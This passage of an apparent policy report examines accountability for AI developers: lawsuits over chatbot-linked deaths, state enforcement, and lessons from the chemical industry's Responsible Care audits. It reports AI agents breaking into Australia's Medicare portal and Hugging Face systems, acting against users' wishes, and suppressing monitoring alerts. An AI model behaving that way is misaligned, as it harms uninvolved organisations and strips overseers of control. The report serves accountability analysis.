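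Critics object that a company gains legitimacy from such an exercise while the public gains no power, which Arnstein would have called tokenism. OpenAI listed greater legitimacy as a key goal of its 2025 study. A company that has consulted 1,000 people can say that the public helped write its rules, even if it chose the questions and picked the answers it liked. One practitioner interviewed by Kallina and colleagues described being under pressure to "try and get the answers that we want".

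Consultation also risks hiding disagreement. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (Bao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) argues that averaging people's preferences can make a model acceptable to the majority while it consistently fails a minority. OpenAI's study focused on preferences that participants shared and left their disagreements for later research. One of OpenAI's grant teams had tried an alternative, presenting a few distinct positions that together covered the range of opinion.

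Defenders of the companies can reply that these exercises are too limited to have much more influence on decisions. A thousand people who read English and answer online surveys cannot represent everyone a model affects. Huang and colleagues avoid claiming that their participants represented the will of the American public. Participants may also miss consequences that specialists would notice. In OpenAI's study, people judged erotica without weighing children's safety or the danger that users would become emotionally dependent on a model. The company's reviewers also had to consider whether a more permissive rule could allow large-scale political manipulation, a risk nobody could see from a single conversation. Companies also cannot share the results of their tests for biological weapons risks with thousands of strangers.

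A more modest defence is that people affected by a decision should be able to comment on it and understand the reasons for it. The Freeman Spogli Institute's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* describes the idea behind Meta's forums in this way. By that standard, a company can make the final decision itself but must explain it to participants. OpenAI came closer to this than Meta because it discussed the proposals it rejected as well as those it adopted.

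These are good reasons not to let an online sample block a release, but they do not explain why companies rarely ask the public about risk at all. Estimating a risk takes expertise, but deciding whether it is worth taking is partly a question of values. Halden AI's engineers are the right people to estimate the chance that their model will help someone shut down a waterworks. If they put it at one in a thousand, the people who drink its water are just as qualified as the engineers to say whether that is too high.

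Confidentiality is also easier to manage with a small group. Under agreed terms, Anthropic already lets METR's staff see material that it will not publish. It could offer similar terms to a dozen citizens chosen by lot and advised by independent experts. That would give a few members of the public a right to inspect, which none of the companies' consultations has offered.

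## People and organisations harmed by AI systems, and those who act for them

Companies choose whom to consult and have seldom chosen people harmed by their products. Those people have had to go to court or find officials willing to act for them. Both routes have produced results since August 2025, though officials hold most of the new rights.

### The Raine lawsuit

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. On 26 August his parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in San Francisco. Their complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI* alleges that ChatGPT encouraged him, and that OpenAI's monitoring flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm but nobody stepped in. OpenAI denies that it caused his death. It told the court that he had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had urged him more than 100 times to seek help.

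Besides damages, the Raines asked the court to order age checks, parental controls and an automatic end to conversations about methods of self-harm. They also wanted an independent monitor to audit OpenAI's compliance every quarter. The main events around the suit, all in 2025, were:

- January: Senator Steve Padilla introduces Senate Bill (SB) 243, a California bill on companion chatbots, which people use for company and emotional support.
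- 25 August: attorneys general write to twelve AI companies about chatbots and children.
- 26 August: the Raines sue. OpenAI publishes a post about users in crisis and promises parental controls.
- 2 September: OpenAI says the controls will arrive within a month and describes a council of experts that it is assembling.
- 5 September: the attorneys general of California and Delaware write to OpenAI about deaths linked to ChatGPT.
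- 29 September: OpenAI releases the controls.
- 13 October: Governor Newsom signs SB 243.
- 14 October: OpenAI names the eight members of its council.

### What the suit did and did not cause

The attorneys general sent their first letter a day before the Raines sued, so the suit cannot have prompted it. *Attorney General Bonta Warns AI Companies*, from the California Attorney General's Office, attributes the letter to reports of sexually inappropriate conversations between chatbots and children.

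Padilla's bill, SB 243, was also well advanced by August. Megan Garcia, another bereaved parent, had more to do with it than the Raines did. Her 14-year-old son died in 2024 after using a Character.AI chatbot. She sued the company that October and later campaigned for the bill. The Raine case brought more publicity shortly before the final votes, but nobody can say whether the bill would have failed without that publicity.

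The link to the parental controls is stronger. In its post of 26 August, OpenAI said it had meant to share its plans after its next major update, but was doing so early because of recent cases of people using ChatGPT in a crisis. Some of the work had already begun, however, and OpenAI had started convening its experts earlier in the year.

The letter of 5 September, from attorneys general Rob Bonta of California and Kathleen Jennings of Delaware, refers to the death of a young Californian and to a murder-suicide in Connecticut. Bonta and Jennings had unusual power over OpenAI because the company needed them not to oppose its restructuring plan. They let the plan go ahead that October after obtaining safety commitments. The deaths gave them a reason to press for a bargain that a family could not have made.

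The parental controls give parents a limited right to be notified. Once a parent and a teenager link their accounts, OpenAI may alert the parent if it detects signs of acute distress. The teenager can refuse the link or end it, and OpenAI can change the feature at any time. The expert council can only advise, and OpenAI said when it named the members that it remained responsible for its own decisions.

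SB 243 created a more lasting right. Since January 2026, companies that run companion chatbots in California have needed a published protocol for responding to suicidal users. If they know a user is a minor, they must remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and to take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal costs. Under Illinois's frontier AI law, only the attorney general can sue. But California's legislators removed a requirement for outside audits from SB 243 before passing it, so a family may have to discover a violation itself.

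In December 2025, dozens of attorneys general again sought outside scrutiny, writing to the leading chatbot companies to ask them to let academics and civil society groups test chatbots before release and publish the results without the company's approval. When METR reviewed Anthropic's risk report in spring 2026, Anthropic could still veto what METR published.

### More families and nine states

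The suits have multiplied since. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) lists thirteen new complaints from 13 and 14 October 2026 alone. Eight came from the attorneys general of states including Arizona, Iowa and Nebraska, who used the same lawyers and much of the same wording. Florida had sued in June. The states mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety, especially to parents. Their complaints also mention AI agents that act against a user's wishes, and Iowa brought a separate claim over how OpenAI tests such agents.

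Private individuals brought the other five. One is a mother's proposed class action over OpenAI's collection of children's data. The legal group Tech Justice Law (2026) and its partners filed the rest, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. The group had already filed a dozen cases against OpenAI in California's courts, which have combined many of them into one proceeding.

A family that sues a company can demand internal documents and question employees under oath once the court has rejected the company's attempts to have the case dismissed. This amounts to a right to inspect, though judges often keep such evidence confidential.

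OpenAI made one such attempt in a federal suit over the Connecticut deaths. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that OpenAI wanted the judge to throw out a claim on behalf of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself, because a suit for his mother's estate was already under way in state court. In April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg let both suits continue. He reasoned that whether ChatGPT had encouraged Soelberg to harm somebody else and whether it had encouraged him to harm himself were different questions. The ruling did not decide whether ChatGPT had caused either death.

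### The breach of Australia's Medicare portal

Organisations can be victims too, and some do not know it. On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent accessed patients' records.

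Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed:

1. By 12 August, OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach during a review of past agent activity.
2. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public.
3. The agency's staff noticed the email about 36 hours later and confirmed the weakness on 15 September.
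4. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after the email.

OpenAI had therefore known about the breach for at least 29 days before it told anyone in Australia, and the breach was 83 days old by then. The government was responsible for some of the later delay, but OpenAI was reporting an intrusion into a national health system and could have done more than write to a public inbox.

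If a 15-day reporting deadline like the one in California's SB 53 had started on 12 August, OpenAI would have missed it by two weeks. But reports under that law go to a state office, which does not have to tell the organisation whose system an agent entered, so the victim may not find out even when a report is on time.

OpenAI apologised publicly in late September (SBS News, *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites*, 2026). On 6 October its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised again to a parliamentary committee in Sydney. He said the company's response "was not good enough" (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026). Altman had declined to appear.

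Kwon said OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting those affected. It is reasonable to take a few days for this, since a false alarm wastes people's time, but it is a poor reason to wait a month when the agency might have fixed the vulnerability within hours. Kwon also agreed that the breach might not have become known if OpenAI had kept quiet, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

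OpenAI now promises to notify affected parties immediately, even if it has only partial information. It has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents, and is reviewing the agents' activity back to November 2025. These organisations received notice only through company policy. Australia's government is considering compulsory reporting of AI-related security incidents, which OpenAI says it would welcome. The government also plans AI safety legislation for 2027. A compulsory reporting law could turn OpenAI's promise into a lasting duty, and its drafters would have to decide whether developers must notify the victim or only the government.

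Australia's patients and voters have depended on officials throughout. They learned of the breaches when Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced them in late September. The internal messages became public two months later because Senator Fatima Payman requested them. Ministers also have other interests to weigh, since the government wants American AI companies to invest in Australia.

The inquiry may also create extra work for potential victims. Kwon suggested that Australian organisations spend more on protecting their websites against AI agents. The advice is sensible, because criminals will use agents too, but it means that organisations with no part in building the technology will pay for some of the protection against it.

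### The Federal Trade Commission and California

American officials have more power to demand evidence than a website's owner does. On 30 September 2026, an official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. Axios reported that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, so the disclosure cannot have prompted it.

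In September 2025, the FTC had also ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Character.AI, to answer questions about children who use chatbots as companions. In both inquiries, the agency has the right to inspect. People harmed by a product have no right to see what the FTC collects, and they cannot sue under the federal law it enforces.

California went further on 16 November 2026, when Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in and other incidents. He had served the company with an investigative subpoena the month before. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) sets out the state's two claims, both under laws much older than modern AI. The first is that OpenAI broke California's Unfair Competition Law by misleading people about the safety of its development and testing and by letting agents enter other organisations' systems.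 The second is that its unsafe testing is a public nuisance, which in law means conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people.

Bonta described the break-in as one of 80 known incidents. That number comes from OpenAI, which told his office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. It is not a count of cyberattacks confirmed by investigators.

The state wants penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the two named defendants would together owe $400,000. OpenAI says it spends more than that every day on reviewing its agents' past activity. The total could be far higher if the court counted each misleading statement separately, but the other remedies probably matter more. Bonta has asked the court to make OpenAI change how it operates and give up any profits it gained through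 misconduct.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit seemed to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) also quotes him calling OpenAI's response to the incident "extensive and transparent". He cited the technical and independent reports the company had published and its stronger safeguards.

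The first part of this answer is weak, because other companies' failures do not show that OpenAI's safeguards were adequate. The point about transparency is better, because much of what Bonta alleges comes from OpenAI's own disclosures, including its October report that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts. A rival that had looked less carefully, or published less, would have been harder to sue. Bonta argues that OpenAI has still hidden the full extent of the problem. But if voluntary disclosures become evidence in court, other companies may disclose less, which is a good reason to make incident reporting compulsory for all of them.

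No court has ruled on the claims. If California wins, it can enforce any orders against OpenAI, and any penalties will go to public funds. The state also wants OpenAI to return money or property it acquired unfairly, which might help customers who paid for its products. Hugging Face would probably benefit only from OpenAI taking more care, since the Unfair Competition Law does not provide damages.

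Bonta sued even though his state benefits greatly from the industry. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) cites a finding that California attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and says the money helped turn a state deficit into a surplus. Another attorney general might have given that benefit more weight, and Hugging Face could not have forced the state to sue.

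### Hugging Face as victim and possible evaluator

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic named Hugging Face among the organisations it was talking to about becoming evaluators. Reuters described the two as "in talks", and Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) called the conversations initial. The companies have not announced an agreement, a level of access or a date, and Anthropic can still decide not to grant Hugging Face a right to inspect.

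If the talks succeed, Hugging Face will examine Anthropic. That role would not let it check whether OpenAI, the Anthropic competitor whose agents attacked Hugging Face, has fixed the problem. OpenAI did not make the offer, and Hugging Face is not among the four assessors that OpenAI named in November.

Its right to publish might also be narrow, because Anthropic wants to approve reports by new evaluators. The Indian Express's *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews, a fight* describes an existing contract that bars an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent.

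Hugging Face would bring useful experience. It has seen how hundreds of agents behaved when they attacked it, and it hosts a vast number of models. At a conference reported in Cadena 3's *Evaluadores de IA embebidos*, its head of policy, Irene Solaiman, said that trust in an evaluation depends partly on whether others can reproduce it, which requires enough access to the model. She also thought the industry needed much clearer standards for who is qualified to be an embedded evaluator, and for which tasks.

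Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, puts the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe at close to zero, according to Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026). METR and Apollo take such risks much more seriously. A sceptic might catch weak arguments that METR and Apollo would accept, but might also give less attention to the dangers that Anthropic's safety framework was written to address. Delangue also has a commercial interest, because his platform depends on developers continuing to publish their models.

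A more serious difficulty is that Nvidia may soon own Hugging Face. In September 2026 it agreed to buy the company for $12.93 billion, and it expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027. NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say* reports that the Justice Department has asked whether the deal would let Nvidia capture a fundamental distribution point for AI. Nvidia also backs Anthropic and OpenAI, and much of the industry uses its chips.

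Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* lists the independence criteria for evaluators, including Anthropic's ban on financial ties. If that ban covers an evaluator's parent company, Hugging Face might meet the criteria before its sale to Nvidia and fail them afterwards. A critical report could reduce the value of Nvidia's investment in Anthropic or lead Anthropic to buy fewer Nvidia chips. Nvidia has promised that Hugging Face will keep supporting other companies' chips and models, which protects the platform's customers but does little for its independence as an evaluator.

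### People who cannot sue

Lawsuits work best for people who can point to a particular injury. Private individuals can sue under California's Unfair Competition Law only if they have lost money or property, and over a public nuisance only if it harmed them in some special way. The attorney general does not have to show either, which is why Bonta could sue over a danger to the whole public.

People who face a risk that has not yet caused harm have the greatest difficulty suing. Suppose Halden AI releases a model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of shutting down a waterworks that serves 100,000 people. On average, the release would cut off water to 100 people, the same number as if it were certain to cut off a street of 100 residents. But in 999 cases out of 1,000, nobody loses water, so nobody has an injury to show a court. In the remaining case, 100,000 people can sue, but only after the damage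 is done.

Some harms are spread too thinly for individuals to sue over. If a chatbot gives a million people slightly worse tax advice, each might lose $20, or $20 million in total, but few would hire a lawyer to recover $20. A class action can combine such claims if the losses are similar enough, but it helps much less when people cannot tell that AI caused their loss.

Several nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, are trying to act for the wider public. They sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX a few days before California sued OpenAI. Sostav's *Власти Калифорнии подали иск против OpenAI из-за рисков для общественной безопасности* (2026) reports that they want the companies to suspend further AI development because the companies cannot adequately control their systems. The power to force a suspension would be a right to block, the highest of the five levels, and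 it would protect people no model has yet harmed. The nonprofits will probably have to persuade a court that they are entitled to bring the case.

Officials can fill some of these gaps, but usually for people within their own territory. British Columbia has sued OpenAI over a school shooting there, alleging that the company failed to report the attacker's violent activity on ChatGPT, according to Khaleej Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). Bonta's complaint cites the breaches in Australia as evidence, but his office represents Californians. A country with a smaller market and no AI safety institute may find it harder to get a senior executive to fly in and apologise.

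## What happened when the chemical industry admitted outside checkers

Evaluators, auditors and courts have been trying to make AI developers safer for only about three years, too short to tell whether involving outsiders works. The chemical industry has a longer record. Its main safety programme, Responsible Care, began in Canada in 1985 and came to the United States in 1988. American members at first checked themselves, later reviewed one another, and from 2005 had to hire outside auditors. Researchers have measured pollution and accidents before and after that change.

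### From self-assessment to outside auditors

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Another leak followed at the company's plant in Institute, West Virginia. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990. Only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished one chemical company from another, so an accident at one firm could damage the reputation of a more careful one. The industry also expected stricter laws.

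The main American trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, made Responsible Care a condition of membership. Members accepted ten principles and six codes, which together contained more than 100 management practices. The codes described what companies should do but not what they had to achieve. One called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases", which a company could satisfy by redesigning its production or by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the result. One of the association's board members called its approach to enforcement a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". When King and Lenox wrote, the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

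Large firms joined first. About 130 of the roughly 1,500 chemical companies that King and Lenox studied were members in 1990, and they were bigger, better known and more polluting than the others. By 1996 there were 160 members, and the newcomers differed little from the founders. Many smaller firms probably encountered the programme only as suppliers or customers, because under two of the codes members were to audit the firms they traded with and train them where necessary. Companies that handled chemicals without making them could also join as partners.

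People living near the plants gained less than the codes promised. The association had started a community programme in 1985 and later made it one of the six codes. This code encouraged companies to listen to their neighbours, for instance through community advisory panels. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) describes how a campaign group tested the companies' openness in 1992 by telephoning 192 plants belonging to members. The group asked nine questions about policies that the association's programme required them to make public, though the public had no way to enforce that requirement. Only about 19 plants answered every question. When the group repeated the exercise in 1998, a quarter of the plants were willing and able to share the information.

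The association introduced peer review in 1996, between those two tests. People from other chemical companies examined a member's procedures at its headquarters and plants, but did not look for legal violations or measure emissions.

The association approved compulsory outside certification in 2002. Accredited auditing firms would visit each member's headquarters and plants. Every member had to complete a first round between 2005 and 2007, then renew its certificate every three years. *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013 draft) explains that government rules covered 13% of the programme's original activities in 1988 but 75% by 2002. Membership therefore proved much less about a company than before. Outside supporters lost interest, and companies began to distance themselves from the programme.

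Academic criticism may also have helped. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the programme's spokesman responded to Lenox's research by pointing to the new management system and outside verification. King says in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that a federal report credited the research with directly helping to improve the programme.

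The chemical industry started the programme in response to Bhopal but admitted outside auditors only two decades later, when membership was losing its value. Insiders seem to have admitted them more to benefit from the scrutiny than to concede to an immediate threat.

### Whether members cleaned up faster

Comparing members with non-members can mislead because companies chose whether to join, a problem researchers call selection. If heavy polluters joined for the good publicity, members would pollute more than non-members even if the programme worked. If companies joined because they were already planning to clean up, the programme would get credit for improvements it had not caused.

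King and Lenox studied 3,606 plants from 1987 to 1996, before outside certification. They used the Toxic Release Inventory, a government database to which factories must report their emissions of listed chemicals. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They predicted each plant's emissions from its size and its branch of the industry, and measured how far its actual emissions were above or below the prediction. They counted a company as improving if its plants' emissions fell relative to those predictions.

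In King and Lenox's main model, members improved more slowly than non-members. The gap was statistically significant but small, at 0.045 a year on a scale where the standard deviation between companies was 0.8. To deal with selection, they also compared each company with itself before and after it joined or left, which removes any lasting differences between companies. The estimated gap grew to 0.070 but was no longer significant, because few companies had joined or left. Their evidence that the programme failed to speed up members' improvement was therefore stronger than their evidence that the programme slowed it down.

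Weighted for toxicity, emissions across the whole industry nevertheless fell by nearly half. Non-members began improving faster after 1990, while members kept improving at about their old pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped non-members more than members, perhaps by drawing campaigners' and customers' attention to non-members. An association that published only total emissions could have presented the fall as a success for its programme.

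Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, doubted some of the data behind this result. King and Lenox had estimated the size of plants in earlier years partly from the changes in output that companies reported, but a plant whose output had fallen by a fifth might report the change as 0.8, 8 or 80.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger used instrumental variables to deal with selection. An instrumental variable affects whether a company joins but has no other effect on the pollution being measured. In their example, local pressure on a Dow Chemical plant in New Jersey makes Dow more likely to join, which brings its Louisiana plant into the programme too. That pressure gives Dow no direct reason to clean up in Louisiana, so differences in pollution that follow from this kind of pressure are better evidence of what membership does. The method would fail if Dow copied a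 cleaner process from one plant to the other.

An early version of the study covered 2,735 plants between 1988 and 2001. Membership was associated with about 20% more pollution per employee, but most of that difference came from the kind of company that joined. After correcting for this, the figure was 3% to 5%, which could have been chance. The final version, which used a larger sample of 3,278 plants, estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%, enough to cancel more than three years of the average decline. The two versions differ on whether membership did harm, but neither found that it reduced pollution on average.

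The programme did better on accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants over the same years and estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a reduction of 69%. This result depends heavily on the correction for selection, because members' plants had more accidents than other plants in the raw figures.

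The researchers' instrumental variable was the share of a company's emissions that the law already required it to control strictly. Companies with a high share could join at little extra cost, and equipment that traps fumes does not prevent falls or explosions. When the researchers matched members' plants with similar non-members', the estimate shrank to 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Their slides, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, also show that the larger estimate was significant only at the 10% level, a looser standard than the usual 5%, and that there was no clear effect on fatal accidents. The programme probably made plants safer, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

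Finger and Gamper-Rabindran attribute the contrast to what companies stood to gain. Accidents cost a company money through lawsuits and insurance, and workers have their own reasons to avoid them. More attention from senior managers can therefore do a lot to prevent accidents, and the programme had chief executives sign safety reports and answer to their peers. Cutting pollution usually takes expensive equipment, and many of the reported emissions were legal, so companies gained little by reducing them.

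### What certification changed

Two groups of researchers tested certification by comparing changes at members' plants with changes elsewhere in the industry. Suppose emissions fell by 20 tons at the average member's plant after certification began, and by 18 tons at the average non-member's. The researchers would attribute only the extra 2 tons to certification, since new laws and technology presumably explain the rest. This method assumes that members' and non-members' plants would have changed by the same amount without certification. Because members might have differed in ways that affected the trend, the researchers also used instrumental variables.

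The final paper on emissions, *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019), covered 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect on average. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) covered 1,136 plants over the same years and found no significant effect on accidents either.

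The result for accidents is weaker evidence of failure, because serious accidents are rare. In a 2014 draft, Li and colleagues counted 150 in 16 years, about 55 of them at members' plants. Certification would have had to prevent a large share of those for the researchers to detect an effect. They also found that membership no longer clearly reduced accidents after 1995, perhaps because other companies had caught up.

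Both studies also had to work around gaps in the membership records. Li and colleagues called and emailed the association repeatedly, but it refused to say which companies had belonged, even though it had introduced certification partly to be more transparent. They assumed that any company on the lists for both 2001 and 2005 had been a member throughout.

One likely reason for the disappointing results is that the auditors checked whether a company had a system for managing its risks and was making progress, but the standard did not set a level of emissions. Companies still chose their own targets, so one with modest goals and good records could do well even though the auditors were independent.

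Outside checks have worked better elsewhere. Vidovic and colleagues cite two careful studies which found that plants certified under ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, cut pollution more than uncertified ones. Another study found no link between certification and lower emissions. ISO 14001 auditors also look at management systems, so checks of procedures can sometimes help.

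The American nuclear industry enforced its checks more strongly. King and Lenox describe how its self-regulatory body twice gave the government regulator its own assessment of a member, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. They suggest that self-regulation may need "informed outsiders" who can impose penalties. Responsible Care's auditors could become informed, but the penalty for failure was loss of membership, and the association had no record of expelling anyone.

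### What carries over to AI

Like chemical companies, AI developers began with voluntary promises and set many of their own targets. They also share a reputation, since an accident at one company can bring new laws for all of them. And they offered outsiders more after a serious incident, the Hugging Face break-in, though it did far less harm than Bhopal.

Companies that share a reputation have a reason to reassure the public as well as to be safe. King and Lenox point out that a trade association can protect its members by changing how people see the industry without solving the underlying problem. An AI audit that checks only whether a company follows its own safety framework, as Illinois will require, could have the same weakness as Responsible Care's certificates. The FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers, who would also judge the safeguards, come closer to providing what the chemical programme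 lacked.

The contrast between accidents and pollution may also apply to AI. A developer has its own reasons to prevent the theft of a model's weights, so voluntary promises about security might work fairly well. It has less to gain from preventing harm to strangers who may never trace it back to the company. If the chemical industry is a guide, outside checkers need more power over harms of that kind.

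The comparison with AI is weakest on measurement. Researchers could test Responsible Care because the law required both members and non-members to report their emissions and serious accidents. AI has no comparable public record of how dangerous each company's models or practices are, and California's anonymised incident summaries won't provide one.

AI also changes much faster. The chemical industry took about 17 years to go from adopting its programme to requiring outside auditors, and each certificate lasted three years. Anthropic revised its safety framework several times in 2026. An auditor who returned to an AI company every three years would find different models and safeguards, and probably different promises.

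There are also far fewer AI developers to study. The chemical researchers could compare thousands of plants and use conditions at one plant to help explain its owner's decisions about another. Only a handful of companies train the most capable AI models, and each may run its safety work from one central team. If Illinois makes all the largest developers begin audits in 2028, there will be no similar group of unaudited companies to compare them with. Researchers will have to rely on more direct evidence, such as whether auditors find serious faults that the company missed and whether the company fixes them. They can collect that evidence only if someone publishes the auditors' findings.
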